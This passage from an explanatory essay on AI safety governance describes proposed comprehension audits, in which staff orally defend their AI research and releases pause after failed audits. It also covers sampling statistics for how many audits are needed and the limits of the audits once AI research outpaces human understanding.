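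Alignment can therefore improve too slowly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. If each generation makes half as many serious errors per action, but people let it take ten times as many consequential actions, the expected number of serious errors rises fivefold.

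### Auditing what people understand

Leike's plan works only while people understand the research, and a developer could test whether they do. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which examine the staff responsible for a piece of work instead of the work. They know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that requires evidence that staff understand the work as a condition for continuing development.

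An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible for it get too little notice to learn it from scratch. They then explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like an oral thesis defence. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

For every important aspect, at least one person must show adequate understanding. The standard is highest for the design, the software and the reasons behind the team's decisions, and somewhat lower for the results and their analysis. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff have filled the gap in their understanding. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority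 to release anything. The audits would not affect anyone's performance review, so people would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
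|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

Seventeen audits per quarter would therefore be enough to notice if 25% of a company's research contributions would fail an audit. If only 1% would fail, 17 random audits would have a 16% chance of finding one, and a 99% chance would take 459 audits. Auditors could improve these odds by choosing work that shows signs of hasty review.

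An audit also can't show that the work is right, because people can understand an experiment thoroughly and still share its mistaken assumption. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, and those causes are often what an alignment researcher most needs to know.

The audits would be most informative when AI research in a chain starts to exceed what its human supervisors can follow. Even careful and honest teams would then begin to fail the audits, and the rules would stop them from building on work that nobody could explain. A developer would have to slow down until people caught up, or drop the requirement and rely on AI supervisors alone.
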